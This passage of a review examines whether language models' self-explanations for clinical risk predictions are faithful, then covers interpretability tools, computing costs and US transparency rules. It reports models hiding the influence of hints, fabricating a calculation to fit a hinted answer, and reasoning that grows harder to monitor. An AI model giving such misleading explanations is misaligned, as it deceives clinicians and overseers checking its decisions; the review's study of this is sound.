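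Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so omitting the hint does not prove that the stated reasons are false. They repeated the hint test on three small open models, using general knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention it, about the same share as in earlier studies. They then examined these explanations in other ways.

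In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the settings they tried, and 60% in one. The written reasoning had therefore influenced the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that a hint can affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning the model writes.

This shows that the text affects the answer, but not that it accurately reflects why the model wrote it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the hint, inserted a value of 0.8 that would produce a 4, and presented the result as a calculation. The calculation did lead to the answer, even though the model had written it to fit the hint. Insurance status could similarly lead the model to write a more pessimistic account of the same laboratory values.

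Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that a single explanation is often merely incomplete, but a doctor usually reads only one. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be about 90%, yet a doctor who read one would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in the prompt's metadata, and an insurance field in a hospital record is more like metadata than like a professor's opinion.

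The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and Barez and colleagues require one to describe only the important causes of a prediction, not every internal computation. They differ on how much it matters when an explanation leaves out a cause. An explanation that omits the influence of a patient's insurance is inadequate for checking whether a hospital's model treats patients fairly, even if it is called incomplete rather than unfaithful.

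When predicting death after a brain hemorrhage, GPT-5.3 Instant ranked patients about as well without step-by-step reasoning as with it. Some researchers defend chain of thought by arguing that a model cannot solve certain hard problems without writing out the steps, so the text is part of the computation. This may be true of a long mathematical problem, but it is less convincing for this prediction task.

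### From exam questions to patients' risks

As with calibration, results on exam questions may not carry over to risk prediction, where a patient's record may hold hundreds of mostly irrelevant values. Exam questions repeat clues and have fixed options, which may partly explain the low scores on removal tests. The hint results are more likely to carry over, because they depend on a model using information it does not mention, and a hospital record contains much more information that could be used this way.

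Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, studied a language model's explanations for its predictions of acute kidney injury in 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to answer yes or no and rank the five features that mattered most. They compared its rankings with the top five SHAP features of an XGBoost model trained on 8,000 admissions.

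| Prompt for Qwen | Accuracy | Overlap with XGBoost's top five | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49% | 0.15 | 2% |
| Zero-shot, with XGBoost's SHAP features | 52% | 0.66 | 38% |
| Four solved cases | 68% | 0.20 | 1% |
| Four solved cases, with XGBoost's SHAP features | 75% | 0.74 | 82% |

The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. XGBoost's own accuracy was 82%.

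The low overlap in the zero-shot row does not show that Qwen's explanations were unfaithful, because XGBoost's SHAP values describe only XGBoost's predictions. If Qwen relied on other features, a faithful account of its predictions would differ from XGBoost's. For the same reason, the weak correlations between GPT-5.3 Instant's rankings and XGBoost's in the brain hemorrhage study do not show that GPT-5.3 Instant's rankings were unfaithful. Dasula and colleagues do acknowledge that Qwen's rankings are self-reported and may not be faithful.

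In the same study, Qwen with the zero-shot prompt had an F1 score of 0 and an AUROC of 0.500, which is consistent with answering "no" for all 300 patients. If so, patients with failing kidneys got the same answer as those with healthy kidneys, and no feature affected it. Qwen still ranked five features for each patient and reported an average confidence of 86%.

Adding XGBoost's top features to the prompt changed the model's stated reasons far more than its predictions. Overlap with XGBoost's features rose from 0.15 to 0.66, and the stated direction of each shared feature almost always matched XGBoost's, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption". The model gave different reasons for the same patients while its predictions stayed mostly the same, which is better evidence that its explanations are unfaithful than any comparison with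 XGBoost. But the result comes from one small model that predicted no better than chance, so it is weak evidence about stronger models.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

The best evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In it, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will treat a similar case. They tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using seven datasets, three of which are medical and cover heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer.

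In the test, the first language model is given a description of a patient, predicts, for example, whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction. The researchers then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. A second language model guesses the first model's prediction for the new patient, once after seeing only the original prediction and once after also seeing the explanation.

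The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model guesses correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 6% for a set of moral dilemmas to 43% for the diabetes data, across seven datasets.

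These results show that self-explanations carry some information. They also fit what a doctor might want to learn from an explanation, which is whether the prediction would change if the patient were older or had a different kind of pain. Every comparison uses a real patient, so this test avoids the artificial hints and blanked-out phrases of the exam studies.

Much of the benefit may come from general knowledge, however. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. The drop is consistent across model families, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about its decisions that another model's explanation lacks. But most of the gain remained, so the reader apparently learned mainly how a well-informed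 model would judge such a patient, and very little that was specific to the model that made the prediction.

Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. The figure was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave avoiding active measures as its reason. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that explanation.

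That example is close to the insurance case, but the study found no general pattern of explanations leaving out the influence of social characteristics. In the income prediction task, explanations were about as reliable when the two people differed in race, sex or age as when they did not. Explanations were misleading more often when the people differed in education or occupation. In the breast cancer data, explanations were most misleading when patients differed in radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use relevant features.

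Each patient in these datasets has only about ten features, with numbers grouped into ranges, and the model predicts yes or no instead of a risk. Intensive care records are much longer, and explaining a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a predicted risk of 30% should have been 20%. The gain is also an average, so a doctor cannot tell whether the explanation for a particular patient is misleading.

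### Looking inside the model

All of these tests work from outside a model, by changing the prompt and reading the reply. Someone with access to the weights can also examine the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer between prompt and answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that explain a single output from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation itself.

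Attribution estimates how much each part of the prompt affected the output. One version measures how much the probability of the word "dies" changes with a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token. Applied to the woman's record, it might attribute part of the prediction to "Medicaid" and part to her lactate. As with SHAP, related inputs can make these shares hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the computing such methods require limits their use on the largest models.

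Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause a change in a prediction. A researcher runs the model with "private" in the insurance field and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then runs it with "Medicaid", replacing that layer's activations at the insurance field with the saved ones. If the predicted risk drops from 30% to 20%, those activations carried the effect of insurance. If it stays at 30%, the effect may have passed through other activations. Redundancy complicates this test too, because when researchers block one path through a model, another sometimes takes over. Barez and colleagues warn that patching can also have side effects and that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

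A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. They might find one that responds to poverty or public insurance, then switch it off and see whether the predicted risk changes. The labels are human interpretations, and the features do not capture everything in the activations.

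Newer tools turn activations into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model is representing at a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* and have released the code and a public demonstration, but they present the work as preliminary. If "poor" or "uninsured" appeared on the list while a model was processing the woman's record, a researcher would have reason to investigate, but would still have to change the concept and measure the result to find out whether it affected her predicted risk.

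None of the medical studies above used these methods. Afolabi and colleagues could not have, because they tested closed models, and Bolla and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioral. Any account of what internal analysis would reveal about risk prediction is therefore largely extrapolated from other tasks.

Two interpretability teams have also lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now favors research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

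One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hospital that moves to a stronger model may get better predictions but less complete explanations.

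What a hospital can check depends on its access. Many hospitals would use a closed model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and receive replies:

| Method | Possible through an API alone? | What it can show about insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | Yes | Whether the model mentions it |
| Changing the field and asking again | Yes | Whether it changes the predicted risk |
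| Attribution from the model's internal numbers | No | Roughly how much it affected one prediction |
| Activation patching | No | Which activations carried the effect |
| Sparse autoencoder or Jacobian lens | No | Whether the model represented a related concept |

Changing the insurance field is a good test, and the hospital can do it without cooperation from the company that owns the model. Replies vary between runs, so the hospital would have to run each version of a record several times. With 300 records, two versions of each and ten runs per version, the test would take 6,000 requests. The results would show whether insurance affects the predicted risk on average, but not how.

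But someone has to suspect that insurance matters before testing it. Caruana and colleagues' additive model had a graph for every predictor, including those nobody had thought to question. A hospital with only API access has no such graphs. It can test the predictors it already suspects, but it can't rely on the model's own explanation to reveal others. The second half of premise 3 therefore holds for closed models. A hospital can examine an open-weight model further, but no current method gives an account of the model as complete as a short equation.

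## What a prediction costs to compute and to maintain

Premise 5 is that a language model costs far more per prediction than a classical model. "Cost" can mean the price of computing, the time a doctor waits, the electricity used, or everything a hospital spends on the system over its life. A language model is often thousands of times worse on the first three. But a classical model's computing costs almost nothing, so thousands of times that amount can still be a small sum. With a cheap language model, a year of predictions for a busy emergency department costs less than $1,000 in computing. Staff time costs far more with either kind of model.

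### Why longer prompts cost more

A logistic regression with ten inputs needs about ten multiplications and ten additions per patient. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for every token, so a model with 8 billion weights performs around 100 trillion operations to process a record of 6,000 tokens.

Vendors charge for this work by the token:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

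The input is everything in the prompt, and the output is everything the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer. Output tokens cost more because a model can process a prompt's tokens together but generates its reply one token at a time, going through its weights again for each. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) assumes that an output token takes three to five times as much energy as an input token.

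List prices differ by even more. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model it introduces, one of the strongest on sale, at $8 and $40.

Suppose the first day's record of the 70-year-old woman with sepsis, including the notes, comes to 6,000 tokens. By the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is some 4,500 words. The cost of predicting her risk once depends on what else the hospital asks the model to read and write:

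| Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her record, with a short answer | 6,000 | 100 | $0.002 | $0.05 |
| The same, plus five solved cases of equal length | 36,000 | 100 | $0.011 | $0.29 |
| The same, plus 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 36,000 | 2,100 | $0.016 | $0.37 |

The solved cases add the most because each one is as long as her record. Bigan and Dufour's prompts include up to 50 of them. With 50, one prediction would cost about 9 cents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and $2.45 on Claude Fable 5.2.

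### Return visits at two medical centers

Few studies measure accuracy and cost on the same patients. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured both in patients sent home from an emergency department. The task was to predict who would return within nine days and need admission to the hospital. This happened after 1.25% of the 100,000 visits sampled at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and 1.06% of the 10,000 sampled at Vanderbilt.

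The language model ran twice for each patient. It first summarized how severe the patient's condition was, using the notes and the structured data. It then received the summary and the structured data and answered yes or no, and its token probabilities gave the risk. In some versions, the second prompt also included two, four or six solved cases, half of them patients who had come back. Each center's rules allowed only one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash at Weill Cornell and GPT-5 mini at Vanderbilt. Both centers also ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

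| | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, commercial language model | 0.746 (six solved cases) | 0.789 (no solved cases) |
| AUROC, Qwen3-8B | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| AUROC, CatBoost | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| AUROC, logistic regression | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| Tokens per patient, commercial model | 17,632 | 7,599 |
| Time per patient, commercial model | 1.44 seconds | 1.39 seconds |
| Time per patient, classical models | About 0.001 seconds | About 0.001 seconds |

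At Weill Cornell, Gemini's lead of 0.023 over CatBoost was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The researchers tried four versions of the prompt and compared the best one with CatBoost, and the p-value is not adjusted for that choice. Without solved cases, Gemini scored 0.703, below CatBoost's score.

At Vanderbilt, logistic regression scored slightly higher than GPT-5 mini, but the sample contained only 106 return admissions, too few to detect a small difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured data held most of the information that predicts a return, so the notes added little. The two centers also used different commercial models, which could explain part of the difference in results. Qwen3-8B, the only language model run at both centers, did worse than the best classical model at each.

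In the study, CatBoost was trained on 80% of the visits, whereas the Gemini system took its solved cases from the earliest 10%. Gemini therefore needed far fewer labelled records, but 10% of the Weill Cornell sample is still 10,000 visits, including about 125 return admissions. Gemini also needed the same structured data as CatBoost, plus the notes.

A program checked Gemini's Weill Cornell summaries against the information Gemini had received. About 24% of the summaries included at least one clinical fact, usually a diagnosis, that the program could not find in that information. The figure for Qwen3-8B was about 22%. Liu and colleagues treat these rates as a screening signal because the program could not detect an invented story or a wrong judgment of severity.

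The classical models ran on an ordinary processor, and training and prediction together took less than three minutes at each center. A language model takes a second or two per patient, more than a thousand times longer than a classical model, but this delay hardly matters to a doctor discharging a patient. The delay also grows slowly with the length of the prompt, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Adding six solved cases gave Gemini 68% more tokens to process but increased the delay by only 18%.

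The study overestimates how many tokens Gemini would use in practice. It reports that Gemini's better AUROC took about 56,300 tokens per patient, but this is the sum of four separate experiments, with zero, two, four and six solved cases. A hospital would run only one version, and the most accurate used 17,632 tokens per patient. The projection for Vanderbilt, 4,637 million tokens a year for 100,000 patients, is too high for the same reason. The best version there would need only 760 million.

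### The bill for 100,000 patients a year

Liu and colleagues take 100,000 visits a year as typical of a busy academic emergency department. At 17,632 tokens per patient, those visits would use 1.76 billion tokens a year. Liu and colleagues report only combined input and output tokens, so the budget below assumes that 1,000 tokens per patient are output, mostly for the summary. Prices are per million tokens.

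| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost per year | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 | $206 | 0.2 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | $749 | 0.7 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3,245 | 3.2 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $8,653 | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $17,306 | 17.3 cents |

Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the AUROC of 0.746, and the other models might do better or worse. Their token counts would also differ, because each model family splits text differently. For the same prompts, Qwen3-8B used about 23% fewer tokens than Gemini. The assumed ratio of input to output tokens has a limited effect on the annual cost, which would be $4,408 on Gemini 2.5 Flash even if every token were output.

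Reasoning at 2,000 tokens per patient would add $500 a year on Gemini 2.5 Flash and $8,000 on Claude Fable 5.2. Jang and colleagues needed about 30 answers per patient to outperform a single written probability. Running the whole procedure 30 times per patient would raise the yearly bill to about $22,000 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and $519,000 on Claude Fable 5.2.

Google and Anthropic both charge half price for batch processing, where the customer sends many requests together and waits for the results. The delay makes it unsuitable for a doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient, but it would suit a hospital that decides each morning which of the previous day's patients to phone.

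The other discount is for caching, in which the vendor stores the processed form of text that appears in many prompts. Google charges $0.03 instead of $0.30 per million tokens for reading cached text on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The emergency department system has little to cache, because it chooses new solved cases for every patient. If it used the same six for everyone, about 7,100 tokens per prompt could come from the cache, which would save up to $190 a year on Gemini 2.5 Flash and $5,600 on Claude Fable 5.2. Storing the text also costs money, so the actual savings would be smaller. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes or, at a higher price, for an hour. At 100,000 patients a year, one arrives about every five minutes on average, and at night the cache would often expire before the next patient.

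How often a hospital requests predictions can affect the total cost more than any discount. The team treating the 70-year-old woman needs one risk estimate on her first day, which costs between a fraction of a cent and about 17 cents with a prompt of this length. A monitoring system might recalculate the risk of every patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit once a minute, or 10.5 million times a year. That would cost about $79,000 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and $1.8 million on Claude Fable 5.2. A classical model that takes a millisecond per prediction would need about three hours of computing time for the whole year.

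If doctors read the summaries, someone may have to check them for errors, which adds a staff cost to the price of the tokens. At one minute each, checking 100,000 summaries takes 1,667 hours a year. Checking only the summaries for the 10% of patients with the highest risk would take 167 hours. At $100 an hour, those 167 hours would cost $16,700, or 22 times the price of the Gemini 2.5 Flash tokens.

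### Electricity

*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2026) measured the electricity that classical models and language models used to sort texts into categories. On 200 news texts, Llama 3.1 70B used 34.15 watt-hours and got 88% right. The best linear model used 0.0021 watt-hours and got 83% right. The language model used about 16,000 times as much electricity and was five percentage points more accurate.

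The exact ratio is uncertain. The software recorded power only every 15 seconds, too slowly to measure a model that finishes almost at once. It also estimated the processor's power from its specifications, which probably overstated how much the classical models used. Neither problem could explain a ratio in the thousands.

Using more electricity did not always make predictions more accurate. On the study's main dataset, public comments on where Germany should store its radioactive waste, a linear model trained on 189 comments was more accurate than every language model. Language models that reasoned before answering used the most energy on this task and were less accurate than those that answered directly.

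None of these texts were medical, but *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026) measured the electricity used to process clinical notes from a psychiatric hospital in Colombia. Llama3-70B took 81 seconds and 12.2 watt-hours to check 100 notes for one symptom, nearly seven times the electricity that Llama3-8B used. The researchers used a separate prompt for each symptom, so checking a single note for all 109 symptoms in their main analysis would take Llama3-70B about 13 watt-hours. A hospital that prompts separately for death, readmission and kidney injury would likewise process the same record three times.

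The ratio also depends on which classical model is used for comparison. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* describes a program that answers patients' questions before surgery. A small neural network handles medical questions without generating any text, and a language model with 8 billion weights handles small talk. On the same hardware, the small network used 2.23 milliwatt-hours and took 0.10 seconds per request, while the language model used 168 milliwatt-hours and took 8.51 seconds. The energy ratio is about 75, far below 16,000, because even a small neural network does much more arithmetic than a linear model.

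Long reasoning increases electricity use as well as the bill. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights that reasoned before answering used 3,590 joules per prompt, or about 1 watt-hour. A model with half a billion weights that did not reason first used 98.6 joules. The larger model generated about four times as many tokens, so its size must explain much of the 36-fold difference.

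Energy figures from research computers can greatly overstate what a large vendor uses per query. A vendor's server processes many customers' prompts at once (batching), so each load of the model's weights from memory serves all of them. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites measurements of 0.04 and 0.05 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 70B on servers set up this way. A test without such measures came to about 1 watt-hour. The study finds that estimates that ignore these techniques are 4 to 20 times too high. A hospital that sends one prompt at a time to its own server does not get the benefit of batching.

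Zschache and Hartwig found that energy use was almost proportional to running time on a given computer, so running time can give a rough estimate of energy use in the emergency department. At Weill Cornell, Qwen3-8B took 3.68 seconds per patient when given six solved cases, on a graphics card that draws at most about 450 watts. The card would therefore use no more than about 0.46 watt-hours per patient, or 46 kilowatt-hours a year for 100,000 annual patients. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $7 a year.

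*LLM is Not All You Need* (Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay, 2026) compared classical models with Gemini 2.5 and small Gemma models on four medical tasks. It concludes that the delay and carbon emissions from using a large model for a yes-or-no diagnosis are "orders of magnitude higher" than for logistic regression. The paper provides no evidence for this claim, because its experiments recorded accuracy, F1 scores and AUROC, but not time, electricity or emissions. The claim is probably right about logistic regression, given Zschache and Hartwig's measurements.

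### Running the model inside the hospital

A hospital can avoid token charges by running an open model on its own hardware. This also keeps patient data on site and lets the hospital decide when to change versions.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a large language model system at a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital bought a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors for $400,000 and runs Qwen3-235B on it. The model is used as an assistant to summarize records and draft notes, not to make predictions. In the first five months after the pilot, 1,028 people used it.

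The server handles about two requests a second. At that rate, the 200,000 requests for 100,000 emergency patients would take about 28 hours a year. Such a server is not worth buying for one prediction task, but a hospital that already has one could add the task at little extra cost.

Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for a smaller model costs less than $50,000, or up to $10,000 a year over five years. That upper limit is 13 times the emergency department's bill for Gemini 2.5 Flash but less than its bill for Claude Fable 5.2. At low volumes, privacy and control are therefore better reasons than price for running a model locally.

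The emergency department study used even cheaper hardware. Weill Cornell ran Qwen3-8B on one RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games, and the longest experiment took 92 hours. But Qwen3-8B predicted less accurately than CatBoost, which needed no graphics card.

Many hospitals don't have even that much hardware. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports* used an RTX 3090, an older card of the same kind, and considers it unlikely that most UK hospitals have one. Hospitals also need people to run the hardware. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, a survey of users at a German university hospital, lists system engineering and electricity among the burdens and concludes that a single university hospital cannot compete with the servers of a company such as OpenAI.

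### Falling prices and avoided admissions

A common reply to premise 5 is that prices are falling. *Computational paradigms for antimicrobial resistance prediction* cites July 2024 prices for GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 for long prompts, of $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens. At those prices, the emergency department's prompts would have cost about $112,000 a year. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they cost $749, about 150 times less. Prices for top models have also fallen a little, with Anthropic charging 20% less for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

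A hospital's bill may still rise, because newer models in the same product line can cost more. Google Cloud charges $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output on Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026, and both prices double in January 2027. At the doubled prices, moving the emergency department from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise its yearly bill from $749 to $3,245. The hospital could avoid this increase by using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which costs the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, if that model predicts as well on the hospital's patients.

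Another reply is that preventing one or two more return admissions each year would pay for the computing. If a hospital stay costs $15,000, a year of predictions costs a twentieth of one stay on Gemini 2.5 Flash and slightly more than one stay on Claude Fable 5.2. By comparison, the Weill Cornell sample included 1,247 return admissions.

This reply is right about the size of the bill, but the language model has to be compared with a classical model, not with having no prediction. Its extra cost is justified only if it leads to action for patients whom CatBoost would have missed. Liu and colleagues compared Gemini with CatBoost on 18,011 visits, with 231 return admissions. Both models identified 134 of these patients, Gemini alone identified another 30, and CatBoost alone identified another 38. CatBoost found eight more in total, despite its lower AUROC. The counts depend partly on each model's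 threshold, so they don't prove that CatBoost is the better choice, but they provide no evidence that Gemini would prevent more admissions. At Vanderbilt, the extra spending would have brought no measurable improvement over logistic regression.

A prediction also cannot prevent a readmission unless someone acts on it, such as by phoning the patient or arranging an earlier appointment. Even then, some patients will need to return to the hospital.

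### Costs over five years

The best reply to premise 5 is that computing is a small part of what a prediction model costs. A classical model needs labelled records, a connection to the live patient record, testing on local patients and regular checks after launch. If prompting a large language model avoided most of this work, the language model could be cheaper overall despite its higher cost per prediction.

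Zero-shot prompting avoids the work of assembling training data and fitting a model. How much work this saves depends on the outcome. A return admission appears in the hospital's records, so a program can label 100,000 visits. When an outcome appears only in notes, people have to read the notes to label it. Frydman-Gani and colleagues had a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist label 2,000 notes for 136 symptoms.

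Connecting a model to the patient record is harder to avoid. In the emergency department study, both kinds of model used structured data that the hospitals had already converted to a common format, and the language model also needed the notes. *Economics and Equity of Large Language Models* estimates that a data warehouse, the central database that brings a hospital's records together, can cost millions of dollars. It also estimates that a midsized organization that develops and maintains its own language model would spend $2 million to $5 million a year on staff. Prompting a ready-made model takes far fewer people, but the hospital still has to get the patient data into the prompt.

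Testing on local patients is also necessary either way, and a prompted model needs their outcomes for recalibration too.

Maintenance differs more. A hospital can keep a classical model's file indefinitely, but the model grows less accurate as treatments, patients and coding habits change, so someone has to check it and sometimes refit it. A prompted model needs the same checks because a correction fitted to last year's patients can also go out of date.

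Commercial language models add to this work because vendors retire old versions. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and now lists it as retired except on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. When a version is retired, the hospital has to run the new one on past patients, compare the AUROC and calibration, correct the probabilities again and reconsider the decision threshold. Rerunning the predictions for 10,000 patients costs about $75 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so nearly all the expense is staff time.

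The hypothetical budget below compares these costs. The hours are assumptions, as are the staff cost of $100 an hour, the department's 100,000 patients a year, and token prices that stay the same for five years.

| Item | Classical model | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to live records | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Preparing the model or the prompts | 300 hours | 100 hours |
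| Testing on local patients before launch | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Monitoring | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Updates, at 150 hours each | 300 hours (two refits) | 450 hours (three version changes) |
| Total staff cost | $180,000 | $175,000 |
| Computing | Almost nothing | $4,000 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, $87,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Total | $180,000 | $179,000 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, $262,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 |

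On these assumptions, the cheap language model costs about as much as the classical model, and tokens make up only 2% of its total. This near tie is not a finding, because a few hundred hours more or less would make one of them cheaper. One more version change would add $15,000, as much as 20 years of tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hospital that chooses a cheap model should therefore care more about how long the vendor will keep it available than about its price per token.

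Running an open model locally would avoid the forced version changes, which cost $45,000 in this budget. That is close to the price of the hardware for a smaller model, excluding engineering time. The hospital would still have to check the model as its patients change, but it could choose when.

The budget leaves out the time needed to check summaries for errors. Checking them for the highest-risk tenth of patients would cost $16,700 a year, or $83,500 over five years, making even the cheap model much more expensive than the classical one. A hospital could avoid most of that cost by showing doctors only the risk, but doctors would then lose the written reasons that attract many of them to a language model.

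Premise 5 is therefore true of each prediction, but it is a weak objection to using a cheap model to estimate one risk per patient. It is a much stronger objection to using a leading model, to recalculating risks every minute, and to any design that needs dozens of answers or a person to check the text.

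## What transparency rules ask, and whether prompting can meet them

Premise 4 is that decision support needs to be open to inspection. US and EU law require some transparency, but they don't require a model whose whole calculation a doctor can read, a standard that boosted trees would also fail. A hospital that prompts a language model can meet most of the legal requirements by documenting and testing its system, but it can't reliably tell a doctor which facts about a patient produced her risk estimate.

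Transparency about a system covers facts that are the same for every patient, such as what the model is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in tests, where it fails and which version is running. An explanation of an output concerns one patient, for example why a 70-year-old woman with sepsis got a risk of 20% and not 10%. Even excellent test results don't show why her risk was 20%. A list of reasons for that figure would still leave open how often such predictions come true.

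### Independent review in US device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory devices and monitoring equipment.
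2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

Software that clinicians can't check fails the fourth criterion, but it is still legal. It counts as a device, so its maker has to follow the FDA's device rules, which often include an FDA review before sale.

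FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. Software makers must follow the law but not the guidance. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that they describe in plain language the intended patients and users, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's record for the clinician. A complex or proprietary model can meet the criterion, and a summary of its method may be enough.

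In one of the guidance's examples, software uses a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, to suggest follow-up options. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, the maker states its purpose and overall performance, and the decision is not urgent. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't tell which information it used or which key variables influenced the recommendation, and gets too little detail about the data to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

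A prompted language model will list key variables for any patient, but the list may not be faithful to what influenced the recommendation, so it may not fill the last of these gaps. The guidance describes no test for faithfulness. A maker could therefore provide every item on the FDA's list and still mislead the clinician.

How the FDA would treat the woman's risk score depends mostly on how the team uses it. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if the software is used to plan the operation and meets the other criteria. It does intend to regulate software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. A score used once to decide whether to hold an early conversation about goals of care falls between these examples.

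An alarm that warned the team of her sepsis would be a device, since clinicians have no time to review the basis for an alarm. The FDA also treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, so a system that analyzed her hourly vital signs would fail the first criterion whether it used a language model or a four-line equation.

General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly because whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use, and the company behind a chatbot may not intend it for medical decisions. The FDA is still working out its approach. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care.

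### A federal label that ends in December 2026

US hospitals have had another source of information about predictive tools: the certification program for electronic record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The program is voluntary, but certification lets software qualify for incentives in federal programs, as Healthcare Dive explains. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

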